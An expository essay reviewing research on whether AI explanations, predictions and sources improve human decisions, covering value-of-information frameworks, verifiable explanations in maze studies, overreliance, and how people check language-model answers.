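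The method also requires the true state of each past case, which is missing for patients who had no biopsy. If physicians tested only patients whose cases looked suspicious, an estimate from those patients may not apply to the others. The X-ray study avoided this problem by using blood test results as the true state. Its figures therefore measure how well the images and reports predict those results, which are an imperfect guide to heart disease.

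Rich data such as radiographs cause a different problem. No two images are identical, so a flexible program can memorise which one belonged to which patient and appear to predict perfectly. In their paper on the biopsy example, Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and scoring the reasoner on cases not used to form the groups. Using real hospital records and the payoff of 0.5 for no biopsy, they estimated that the information about each patient was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without it.

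The estimate also depends on the prediction program. On the X-ray task, Guo and colleagues got an estimate of 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. They prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, poor calibration can lower the estimate by at most twice the program's average calibration error. But good calibration doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. A program that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, yet its estimate of the value of any information would be zero.

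The most questionable premise is that decisions reveal what people know. Suppose a physician can tell which low-risk patients have a 5% risk of disease and which have a 15% risk, and orders a biopsy for none of them. An AI then starts flagging patients, and is eight times as likely to flag someone with the disease as someone without it. An analyst who sees only "no biopsy" and a flag calculates a 47% risk and concludes that the flag should not change the decision. But the physician knows which flagged patients started at 15%. Their risk is now 59%, and they should have the biopsy. The analyst undervalues the flag because the physician's knowledge did not affect the earlier decisions and so cannot be inferred from them.

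Finer answers, like the deepfake participants' percentages, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the framework, acknowledges that the method accounts only for combinations of recorded information. People's decisions can still show that they know *something* extra. If adding those decisions to the model's inputs raises the benchmark, people have information that the inputs lack or that the analyst's program failed to extract from the inputs.

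### When two are better than one

A model with high complementary value can still make a person's decisions worse. For squared error and some similar ways of scoring, Amin and colleagues prove a simple identity:

actual gain from the AI = value the AI adds to what the person knows − loss from using it badly

They then study the mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on evidence the person has already considered. A physician who sees a shadow and then learns that an AI rated the patient high-risk because of it may count the shadow twice.

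Whether the AI improves a person's decisions depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The AI always helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that a weak AI makes decisions worse. Suppose the overlap is 67% and the person's own evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge, where precision is the inverse of variance. Amin and colleagues' formulas then imply that the AI makes decisions worse if its evidence is less than about 68% as precise as the person's. Between 68% and about 110%, the two together do better than either alone, and above that the AI does best by itself. If the overlap is above 75%, the two together never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions that errors are normally distributed and that the person never learns to discount shared evidence. An ideal reasoner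 would gain from the AI in all of these cases. Amin and colleagues suggest separating what is new in the AI's advice from what is redundant, which an explanation might do.

Another way to measure the loss is to imagine that the person must choose, case by case, between their own answer and the AI's. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) start from the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, and ask how much an ideal reasoner could gain by choosing between their answers. People can miss any such gain by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. A general warning about the AI's accuracy might correct how often people follow it, but to follow it in the right cases, they need information about the individual case.

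Calibrated probabilities are not enough to make that choice. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident source. They prove that almost any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worse source. The only rules that avoid this always follow the same source, except that they may defer to the other when it is completely certain.

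Calibration describes each source separately. The physician's 60% and the model's 60% can each be right on average even if every patient to whom both give 60% is healthy, as long as enough of the patients who get 60% from only one of them are ill. The theorem concerns the worst case, and averaging may work well in most hospitals. Confirming that it does requires knowing that the two sources err independently, or having records of both sources' predictions alongside the actual outcomes.

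Taking turns to revise predictions doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose that one party sees the first of two coin tosses, the other sees the second, and they must predict whether the tosses match. Each can only predict 50%, however often they exchange predictions, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that ruling out such failures requires some condition like "weak learning", which means roughly that whenever the two parties together could beat a fixed guess, at least one of them can beat it slightly alone.

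Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition that is easy to check in an experiment. Assume that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The final answers are then more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone if and only if people are right more than half the time when they overrule the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when people switch to its answer. This almost follows from arithmetic alone, so it can't predict which teams will succeed, but researchers can use it to find which of these two kinds of decision went wrong in teams that didn't.

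Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven studies of clinicians, and in three of them the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI. In a study of colorectal lesions, clinicians alone were right 77% of the time, the AI 73%, and the final answers 80%. When the clinicians disagreed with the AI, they were right 79% of the time if they kept their own answer and 60% of the time if they switched to the AI's. In a study of knee scans, radiologists alone were right 76% of the time and a simulated AI 80%, but the final answers were right only 77% of the time. When the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 46% of the time.

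In all four unsuccessful studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, but the clinicians kept their own answer in most of their disagreements with it. The radiologists, for example, did so in 440 of 507. This suggests that the clinicians were willing to overrule the AI but could not tell when it was wrong. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead see the AI's higher accuracy as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

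## Whether an explanation can tell a person anything new

Clinicians who overrule a model in the wrong cases might do better with an explanation that helped them spot its mistakes. But a short argument suggests that the usual explanations contain nothing these clinicians don't already have:

1. A program computes the explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction.
2. The clinician can see the data and the prediction.
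3. An ideal reasoner draws every conclusion that the data and the prediction support.
4. The explanation therefore cannot improve an ideal reasoner's decisions.

Guo and colleagues prove this in their paper on the biopsy example. If X is the patient's data, Ŷ is the prediction and Z is the explanation, then:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof depends on *garbling*. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without any more information about the state. A blurred copy of a radiograph is a garbling of the radiograph, and so is a one-line summary. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. A SHAP chart is a garbling of the patient's data and the prediction, because the computer draws it from them without any more information about whether the patient has the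 disease. Adding the chart therefore leaves the benchmark unchanged.

LIME makes its altered copies at random, but random choices that are unrelated to the disease add no information about it. Similar past cases could tell a physician who has seen only a few such patients something new, especially if they include how those patients fared. They would tell the ideal reasoner nothing new, because it already knows how often patients like this one have the disease.

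### The prediction is redundant too

The model also computes its prediction from the patient's data, so the same proof applies to the prediction. Guo and colleagues derive the corollary that a reasoner who sees all of the model's inputs gains nothing from its output. For example, an ideal reader of radiographs would learn nothing from a risk score based on the radiograph.

People can learn from a model's output even when they see all of its inputs. In the experiments on fake hotel reviews, the model's advice made people much more accurate, although they could read every word the model had used. If the argument made explanations useless to people, it would make these predictions useless too. It implies only that when someone sees all the inputs, an explanation has to help by making up for that person's limits.

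In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, co-author Jessica Hullman describes two ways an explanation can help. It can give direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, or it can help the person get more information from the inputs and the prediction.

Guo and colleagues measure the direct information by imagining a reasoner who sees the explanation but not the patient's data. The gain from the explanation alone, R(Z) − R(∅), is its *independent value*. The further gain from seeing the data, R(X) − R(Z), is its *contextual value*. The two add up to the total value of the data.

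In the medical example, where the data were worth about 0.12, Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict heart problems from chest radiographs and generated four kinds of explanation. The two kinds based on similar past cases had a higher independent value than LIME and SHAP, but all four were well below 0.12. None of them added much to the decisions in the radiologists' reports either. This makes sense for highlighted images, because a map of the patches that raised the score gives little information about the disease to someone who can't see what is in the patches.

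The results were different for fake hotel reviews, where either highlighted words or similar reviews alone provided roughly 40% to 50% of the available value. The highlighted words are part of the review, so they are themselves evidence.

An explanation with a low independent value can still be useful. An arrow pointing to a corner of a radiograph has almost no value alone, but a radiologist who looks there may find a tumour. A high contextual value, though, is weak evidence that an explanation helps, because even a blank page, with an independent value of zero, has a contextual value of 0.12. The contextual value measures how much more people could gain from the data, and only an experiment with people can show whether a particular explanation helps them gain it.

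### Seeing the data without being able to use them

When the reasoner is a person, the weakest premise is that anyone who can see the data can draw every conclusion from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In standard information theory, these reveal as much about the enemy's plans as the decrypted messages do, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but anyone else can learn almost nothing from them.

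Xu and colleagues define *usable information* by restricting the methods that the reasoner can apply:

usable information = smallest average error without the data − smallest average error with the data

Each "smallest" error is the lowest this reasoner can reach with the methods available to it, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. If every possible method is available, the measure reduces to the standard measure of information, and processing the data can't add any. If the reasoner can read but can't break codes, decrypting a message raises its usable information from about zero to whatever the plain text reveals.

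An explanation can help in the same way as decryption, but so can a prediction. The prediction usually helps more, because it condenses the whole radiograph into one number about the disease. The theory therefore leaves open whether an explanation adds anything once the person has the prediction.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner who might still benefit from an explanation. The first sees the data imperfectly, like a physician who glances at a radiograph, and benefits if the explanation is easier to relate to the disease than the image is. The second has the right beliefs but often fails to choose the best action, and benefits if the explanation helps them judge whether the prediction is correct.

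People may also have too much data to read. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks a few facts from a long record and shows them to a person who has no time to read the rest. The algorithm makes no prediction. The facts are correct even if it chooses them badly, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain errors.

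What the person learns depends on how they interpret the selection. Suppose the algorithm highlights a patient's fever and leaves out the blood pressure. A *naive* reader assumes the blood pressure is typical for a patient with a fever. A *sophisticated* reader knows how the algorithm chooses what to show, and infers that the blood pressure is probably unremarkable because the algorithm would otherwise have shown it. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers.

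They tested this with simulated readers, using data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the readers' loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. The loss was also lower than when readers saw all 43 features other than the price.

This last result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. In Guo and Spiess's model, the algorithm chooses features with access to the whole record, apparently including the price, so it can leave out a feature that would push the reader's estimate the wrong way. In a real decision, nobody knows the answer yet, and an algorithm would have to guess which facts would mislead. The comparison with a fixed list has the same weakness, but the basic idea is sound. A physician with two minutes may learn more from the few unusual entries in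 a patient's file than from the same ten entries for every patient.

### A reader who knows nothing

The ideal reasoner knows too much to benefit from an explanation, but someone can also know too little. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and must sort texts by topic with a model's help. The model labels a text as "sport", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the label "sport", and so get better at guessing the model's output. But the alien doesn't know what basketball or sport is, so it still can't tell whether the label is right.

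Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. An explanation computed only from the model can help people guess the model's output when they can't see the prediction. But when they can see it and have no task-specific intuition, adding the explanation can't help them find the true answer or notice the model's errors any better than the prediction alone. The explanation is connected to the truth only through the model and the input, and the prediction is already the model's best guess from that input. The alien should therefore copy the model every time, which rules out complementary performance.

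The alien's position is rarer than it sounds, because the result depends on two conditions that are easy to break. The prediction shown must be the model's best, and the explanation must come from the model alone.

### What a bare label hides

A label shown without the risk breaks the first condition. If the screen shows only "disease unlikely" for every patient whose risk is below 50%, the physician can't tell a 5% risk from a 15% risk. Making that distinction was worth 0.009 per patient in the earlier example with a 12% threshold. A SHAP chart would reveal the difference because its contributions add up to the model's score, but printing the risk next to the label would reveal it too.

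An explanation can also reveal the model's prediction. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave people a short tutorial on fake hotel reviews and then asked them to judge new ones (*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*). Without further help, participants were right about 60% of the time. Others saw the ten most important words in each review, coloured red if the model associated them with fake reviews and green if it associated them with genuine ones. They were right about 70% of the time, and showing them the model's answer as well made no significant difference. Participants who saw the same words in shades of blue did no better than those without further help.

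People seem to have benefited mostly from seeing whether the colours pointed to a fake or a genuine review. A reader who sees eight red words and two green ones can infer that the model classified the review as fake. An experiment that compares such highlights with no help could easily credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the prediction.

### Adding the model's track record

Chen and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the second condition by adding error rates to explanations. For example, the display could show that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important reason for calling a review fake. Even the alien could use this without understanding the word.

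The figure's usefulness depends on what the person could do instead of following the model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time in half of the cases and 60% in the other half, and the explanation shows which half a case belongs to. An alien should follow the model in both halves, so the figures don't help it. A person who is right 70% of the time in either half should follow the model in the first and use their own judgement in the second. They would then be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

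The improvement comes from records of the true answers, which are not part of the model. An ideal reasoner would already know the error rates, but few real users would.

### What the physician knows and the model does not

Guo and colleagues' proof holds even when physicians know things about a patient that the model doesn't, as they often do. If the physician also sees all of the model's inputs, an ideal reasoner in the physician's place can combine them with the extra facts without an explanation.

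The explanation can inform even an ideal reasoner when the physician has the extra facts but cannot see the model's inputs. Suppose the physician sees only the model's risk estimate, 30%, but also knows that the patient recently had pneumonia, which can leave a harmless shadow. Among such patients, half scored 30% mainly because of a shadow and have a true risk of 6%, while the other half scored 30% because of other evidence and have a true risk of 30%. Their average risk is 18%, so with a 12% threshold the physician would order a biopsy for all of them. An explanation that showed where the score came from would spare the first half a biopsy. If forgoing a biopsy has a payoff of 0.12, the explanation would raise the average payoff per patient by 0.03.

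A careful physician could get the same benefit by looking for the shadow on the radiograph, but people don't always combine advice with their own knowledge so carefully. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) expected people to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had valuable information it lacked. Guo and Spiess cite the paper's finding that "feature transparency" reduces this bias. A list of the features an algorithm uses is the same for every case, so it contains no information about any particular one, but it can still help people recognise when they have information the algorithm lacks.

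### Judging the model's reasons

Most explanations come without error rates, and physicians can often see the data. The explanation then adds a chance to compare the model's reasons with what the physician already believes. Chen and colleagues distinguish two judgements people can make. One is *relevance*, or whether the model used the right information, as when a physician rejects a diagnosis based on an ID number. The other is *mechanism*, or whether the information changes the prediction in the right direction. Someone who believes that educated people reoffend less often would distrust a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant has a degree.

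Either judgement can reveal an error only if the belief behind it is correct. Chen and colleagues at one point use "Chicago" as an example of a cue that people would recognise as irrelevant to whether a review is fake, so that they would be right to distrust a prediction based on it. Later they explain why the word does help to identify fake reviews in this data set. A reader who followed the first intuition would therefore reject some of the model's correct answers.

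The explanation must also describe the model accurately. In an earlier blog post, Hullman recounts a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg about extended SHAP scores, which cover both single inputs and combinations of inputs. These scores are guaranteed to recover the model's formula only if they cover combinations as large as any the model uses. Ordinary SHAP scores cover only single inputs, so for a large neural network each score is an average over an enormous number of combinations. A physician who objects that a shadow shouldn't lower the risk may be responding to an average that is a poor guide to how the shadow affected the prediction for this patient.

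To test whether people compare explanations with their intuitions, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each profile gave an age and a level of education. The researchers also showed participants a made-up prediction and made up which feature had mattered more to it. For 106 participants, they labeled the features only "feature A" and "feature B", so these participants, much like the alien, had little intuition to compare the explanation with.

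Participants who saw anonymous features agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. The researchers had arranged for half of the predictions to go against the person's education, so someone who judged by education alone would have agreed with the model 50% of the time, close to the rate for the group that saw real names. This result shows that people rely less on a model when they have their own ideas about the task. It doesn't show that they used the explanations, because everyone saw explanations and hiding the names also made the profiles meaningless.

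Another comparison better isolates the explanation's effect. Chen and colleagues looked at the 70 participants who believed that education and age both raise income, but that education matters more. For one pair of profiles, the model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree and a low income for an older person who had left school after middle school, and the explanation highlighted education. A second pair had nearly the same profiles and predictions, but the explanation highlighted age. Participants agreed with the model 90.7% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. The explanation's fit with their intuition therefore changed agreement by about seven percentage points.

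The experiment could measure whether people agreed with the predictions, but not whether their answers were accurate, because the profiles didn't describe real people with true incomes. If a sensible explanation makes people more willing to accept a prediction, it will help them when the prediction is right and harm them when it is wrong. Accuracy will improve only if sensible explanations accompany correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, which the experiment couldn't test.

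### Learning from the model

An explanation that contradicts people's intuitions can also help them if it teaches them something true. In the "Chicago" example, Lai and colleagues used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes by people who had never stayed at the hotels and had to imagine their visits. People who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there mention specific places. Someone who understands this can apply it to reviews of Boston hotels, where remembering only that "Chicago" is suspicious would not help.

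The highlights didn't convey the reason. In a small study, Lai and colleagues listened to people as they worked through the tutorials. Seven of the 12 participants who had seen highlighted examples matched words from memory, and all 12 were confused about why the model had picked those words. Some made up reasons to help them remember. But one noticed that a suspicious review offered nothing specific, which is close to the real explanation.

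In a larger experiment with 480 people, those who had taken a tutorial were about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews without further help. This was better than people without training, but the model that supplied the tutorial's examples scored 86.3%. Guidelines from scientific papers, such as that genuine reviews contain more concrete detail, worked about as well as the examples. Lai and colleagues also compared this model, which simply adds up a weight for each word, with a neural network that scored 90.9%. People did better with tutorials and explanations from the simple model, even though it was less accurate.

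Chess is a more encouraging case. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the standard theories of information imply AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because everything it knows follows from the rules and a short training program. No person can work all of that out from the rules, although an ideal reasoner could.

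Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what people knew. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four players is a very small sample, and solving selected positions is easier than winning games. But the grandmasters learned something new from the model, even though it followed entirely from rules they had known since childhood. Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, a grandmaster can play out a surprising move on the board and see why it works.

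## Explanations that let a person check the answer

A chess grandmaster can check AlphaZero's moves instead of taking them on trust. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check a model's answer in this way. By improvement they mean complementary performance, where the person and the model do better together than either does alone. A *verifiable explanation* lets a person check whether an answer is right with less effort than working it out unaided.

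### A path through a maze

Their main example is deciding whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only an AI's "yes" has to solve the maze to check it, and then no longer needs the AI. A person who accepts every answer can't do better than the AI alone. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall and solve only the mazes where it does. This can help even if the AI is worse at mazes than the person.

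Fok and Weld compare the maze with NP-complete problems, whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Computers solve even large mazes quickly, so mazes aren't hard in this technical sense, but they are hard for people, and a drawn path saves a person the search.

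The check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute one. A line that crosses a wall shows that this path fails, but another path may exist, so the "yes" could still be right. The check can also fail if the question changes slightly. Suppose the person must say which of three exits is closest to the entrance. A path to the recommended exit shows that someone can get there, but not that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, while showing the shortest path to each exit would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path was the shortest, unless the maze had only one path to each exit.

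An explanation can still help if it makes the answer easier to check, even if it doesn't let a person check it completely. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the route might be enough to help.

### Highlighted text

Highlighted text lets a reader check the answers to some questions but not others. If the question is when a bridge opened, the reader can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives the year. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, the AI might answer "favourable" and highlight "beautifully shot" in a review that goes on to call the film tedious. The highlight makes the answer believable, but the reader has to read the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong. In the sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues, highlights of this kind helped no more than the model's confidence score.

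Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification. They judged that five did, including mazes and trivia questions, and people using the AI achieved complementary performance in all five. People achieved it in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, predictions with confidence scores had the same effect without explanations. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results had come out, so knowing where explanations had helped could have influenced which ones they judged to allow verification.

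Research on groups of people gives the idea some independent support. When one person can demonstrate a puzzle's solution to another, a group needs only one member to find it. The others must know enough to recognise that it is correct, just as the person with the maze must know that a path can't go through a wall.

### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 participants. In each maze, participants had to find the true exit among four possible ones. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path always went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong.

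In the first study, 170 people saw only the recommended exit, and another 170 also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The table shows how much the highlighting reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points.

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
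| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The highlighting clearly helped only in the hard mazes, where it also made people's final answers more accurate. The result for medium mazes is inconclusive.

Another 170 people saw the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and no fewer than people who saw no explanation. The directions and the highlighting contain the same information, so the difference must come from how hard each was to use.

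In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong answers. But software that can detect the crossing could reject the path automatically, so the studies are better evidence about when people check than about where human checking is needed. A person is more useful when checking requires knowledge the software lacks.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could gain from it. Suppose a correct answer to a maze pays 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five. Someone who accepts every answer earns 40 cents per maze on average, so checking is worth at most 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer pays 1 cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. When the researchers offered these two bonuses to 114 people, the larger one reduced overreliance. In another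 study, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

This could explain some of the earlier experiments in which explanations made no difference. If reading an AI's argument about a passage takes as long as answering the question from the passage, people have no new reason to check. But real explanations are rarely as accurate as these paths, and only 50 cents was at stake in the maze, while a physician has much more at stake and probably less time.

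### Two meanings of appropriate reliance

This measure of overreliance counts every accepted wrong answer as a failure. Fok and Weld call this standard *outcome-graded reliance*, under which people should follow the AI's advice when it turns out to be right and reject it when it turns out to be wrong. They object that people have to decide before they know the outcome. Suppose a lender gets two identical loan applications and the same advice about both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the lender should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although the lender could not have told them apart.

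Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which means following the AI whenever one would expect it to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and that decision is still reasonable if the AI turns out to be wrong. The expectation can also depend on the case. Experienced photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. A physician who knows that a model rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive results and scrutinise only the negative ones.

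People can also meet the outcome-graded standard and still decide badly. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but gives explanations that show perfectly whether it is right. One person who uses it is 80% accurate alone and another is 50% accurate. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise give their own. If they are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest, their final accuracy is:

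0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both people follow the AI exactly when they should, but one is right far more often than the other. Anyone who knew only the AI's track record would ignore it, but because both people can check its answers, it improves their decisions.

### Answers that nobody can check

For many decisions, an explanation can't let a person check the answer as they could check a route through a maze. A judge can check that a defendant has two prior offences, but this doesn't show whether the defendant will commit another. No explanation could show that, because the answer depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. The biopsy patient's disease is already present or absent, but a highlighted radiograph can't show which, so the physician needs the biopsy.

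In such cases, an explanation can usually only reveal a bad reason. A radiologist should worry if a lung-cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld explain why this seldom leads to complementary performance. Models often make mistakes for believable reasons, so the explanation looks fine. A bad reason can also accompany a right answer, which the radiologist may then wrongly reject. Even a radiologist who avoids that mistake has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the model has saved no time.

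An explanation can also pass a check but lead to a wrong answer. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a system for puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. The system writes its rule as a program, so anyone can check it by running it on the examples. It found programs that fit all the examples in 106 of 120 puzzles, but it solved at most 68. Someone who accepted every program that fit would have been wrong at least 38 times. A person might do better by rejecting rules that seem unnatural, because the puzzles' designers chose examples that would lead people to the intended rule.

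In their paper on the biopsy example, Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's thesis. They argue that verifiability makes an explanation useful only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the state, and that explanations can help in other ways. A warning that a model is often wrong doesn't let a physician verify any particular answer, but it may lead the physician to rely more on information the model doesn't have. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, although a few words can't prove that a review is fake. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

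The two sides partly judge explanations by different standards. Guo and colleagues count any improvement in a person's decisions, while Fok and Weld ask for complementary performance, which people may not reach even after improving a great deal. Fok and Weld also accept partial verification, so they could say that an arrow pointing to a tumour makes a diagnosis easier to check. But if they counted every helpful explanation as partial verification, no experiment could prove them wrong. Their thesis is most informative when someone can say beforehand what a person would check and how much effort the explanation would save.

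### Does an explanation have to describe the model?

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. If the AI had guessed the exit of the maze and a separate program had drawn the path, the path would be unfaithful but just as easy to check. Fok and Weld therefore think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards, and others can still check the justification. The full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could practically use it to check an answer.

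Faithfulness matters more when people judge the model's reasons instead of its answer. Suppose a physician rejects a diagnosis because, according to the explanation, the model used the patient's ID number. If the model didn't use it, the physician has made a mistake. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may also help people learn over time what a model can and can't do.

The distinction is easy to miss with language models, which usually give reasons with their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed. But someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right can check it against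 a good source, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Checking a language model's sources

Kim and colleagues then tested explanations and sources on 308 people. Each person had a language model's help with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people got right unaided, and arranged for the model to be right half the time. Some of the model's responses came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

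| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Even so, people with sources alone were right only 52.6% of the time, barely more often than if they had copied all of the model's answers. If people behaved the same way with a better model, adding an explanation to the sources would raise their overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time.

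One reason for the small benefit is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened a source may have been more careful anyway, and they were still usually wrong when the model was, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

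Some explanations contained evidence against their own answer. One response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Spotting the contradiction takes only simple arithmetic, but most people still followed the model. None of the model's right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

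Other studies also find that people seldom check sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a checking rate of just under 10%. When people did check citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no sign that people noticed invalid references, even though they spent more time on answers with references.

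People check answers much more when checking takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI's verdict about a claim, with two passages of evidence one click away on the same screen. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. The instructions also told participants to ignore what they already knew, which probably gave them more reason to read the passages than they would have in everyday use.

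A short passage from the source can also help people check an answer better than an explanation written by a model. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and faster. People who saw a language model's explanation were also fast but missed more errors. For complex answers, the whole article may still be safer, because a few paragraphs can leave out something important.

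### Checking a language model's reasoning

Mathematical answers often come with reasoning instead of sources, and readers can check that reasoning only if they know enough about the subject. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75% and of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. The groups had only 25 people each, so the second difference could easily be due to chance.

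The layout of the reasoning can matter more when problems are easier. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find errors in solutions to school maths problems. People who read the solutions as ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time. Those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram were right 85.6% of the time and took about seven seconds less per problem. As with the highlighted maze, the improvement came from making the same reasoning easier to follow. Because 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, the study tested how well people find mistakes more than how well they recognise correct work.

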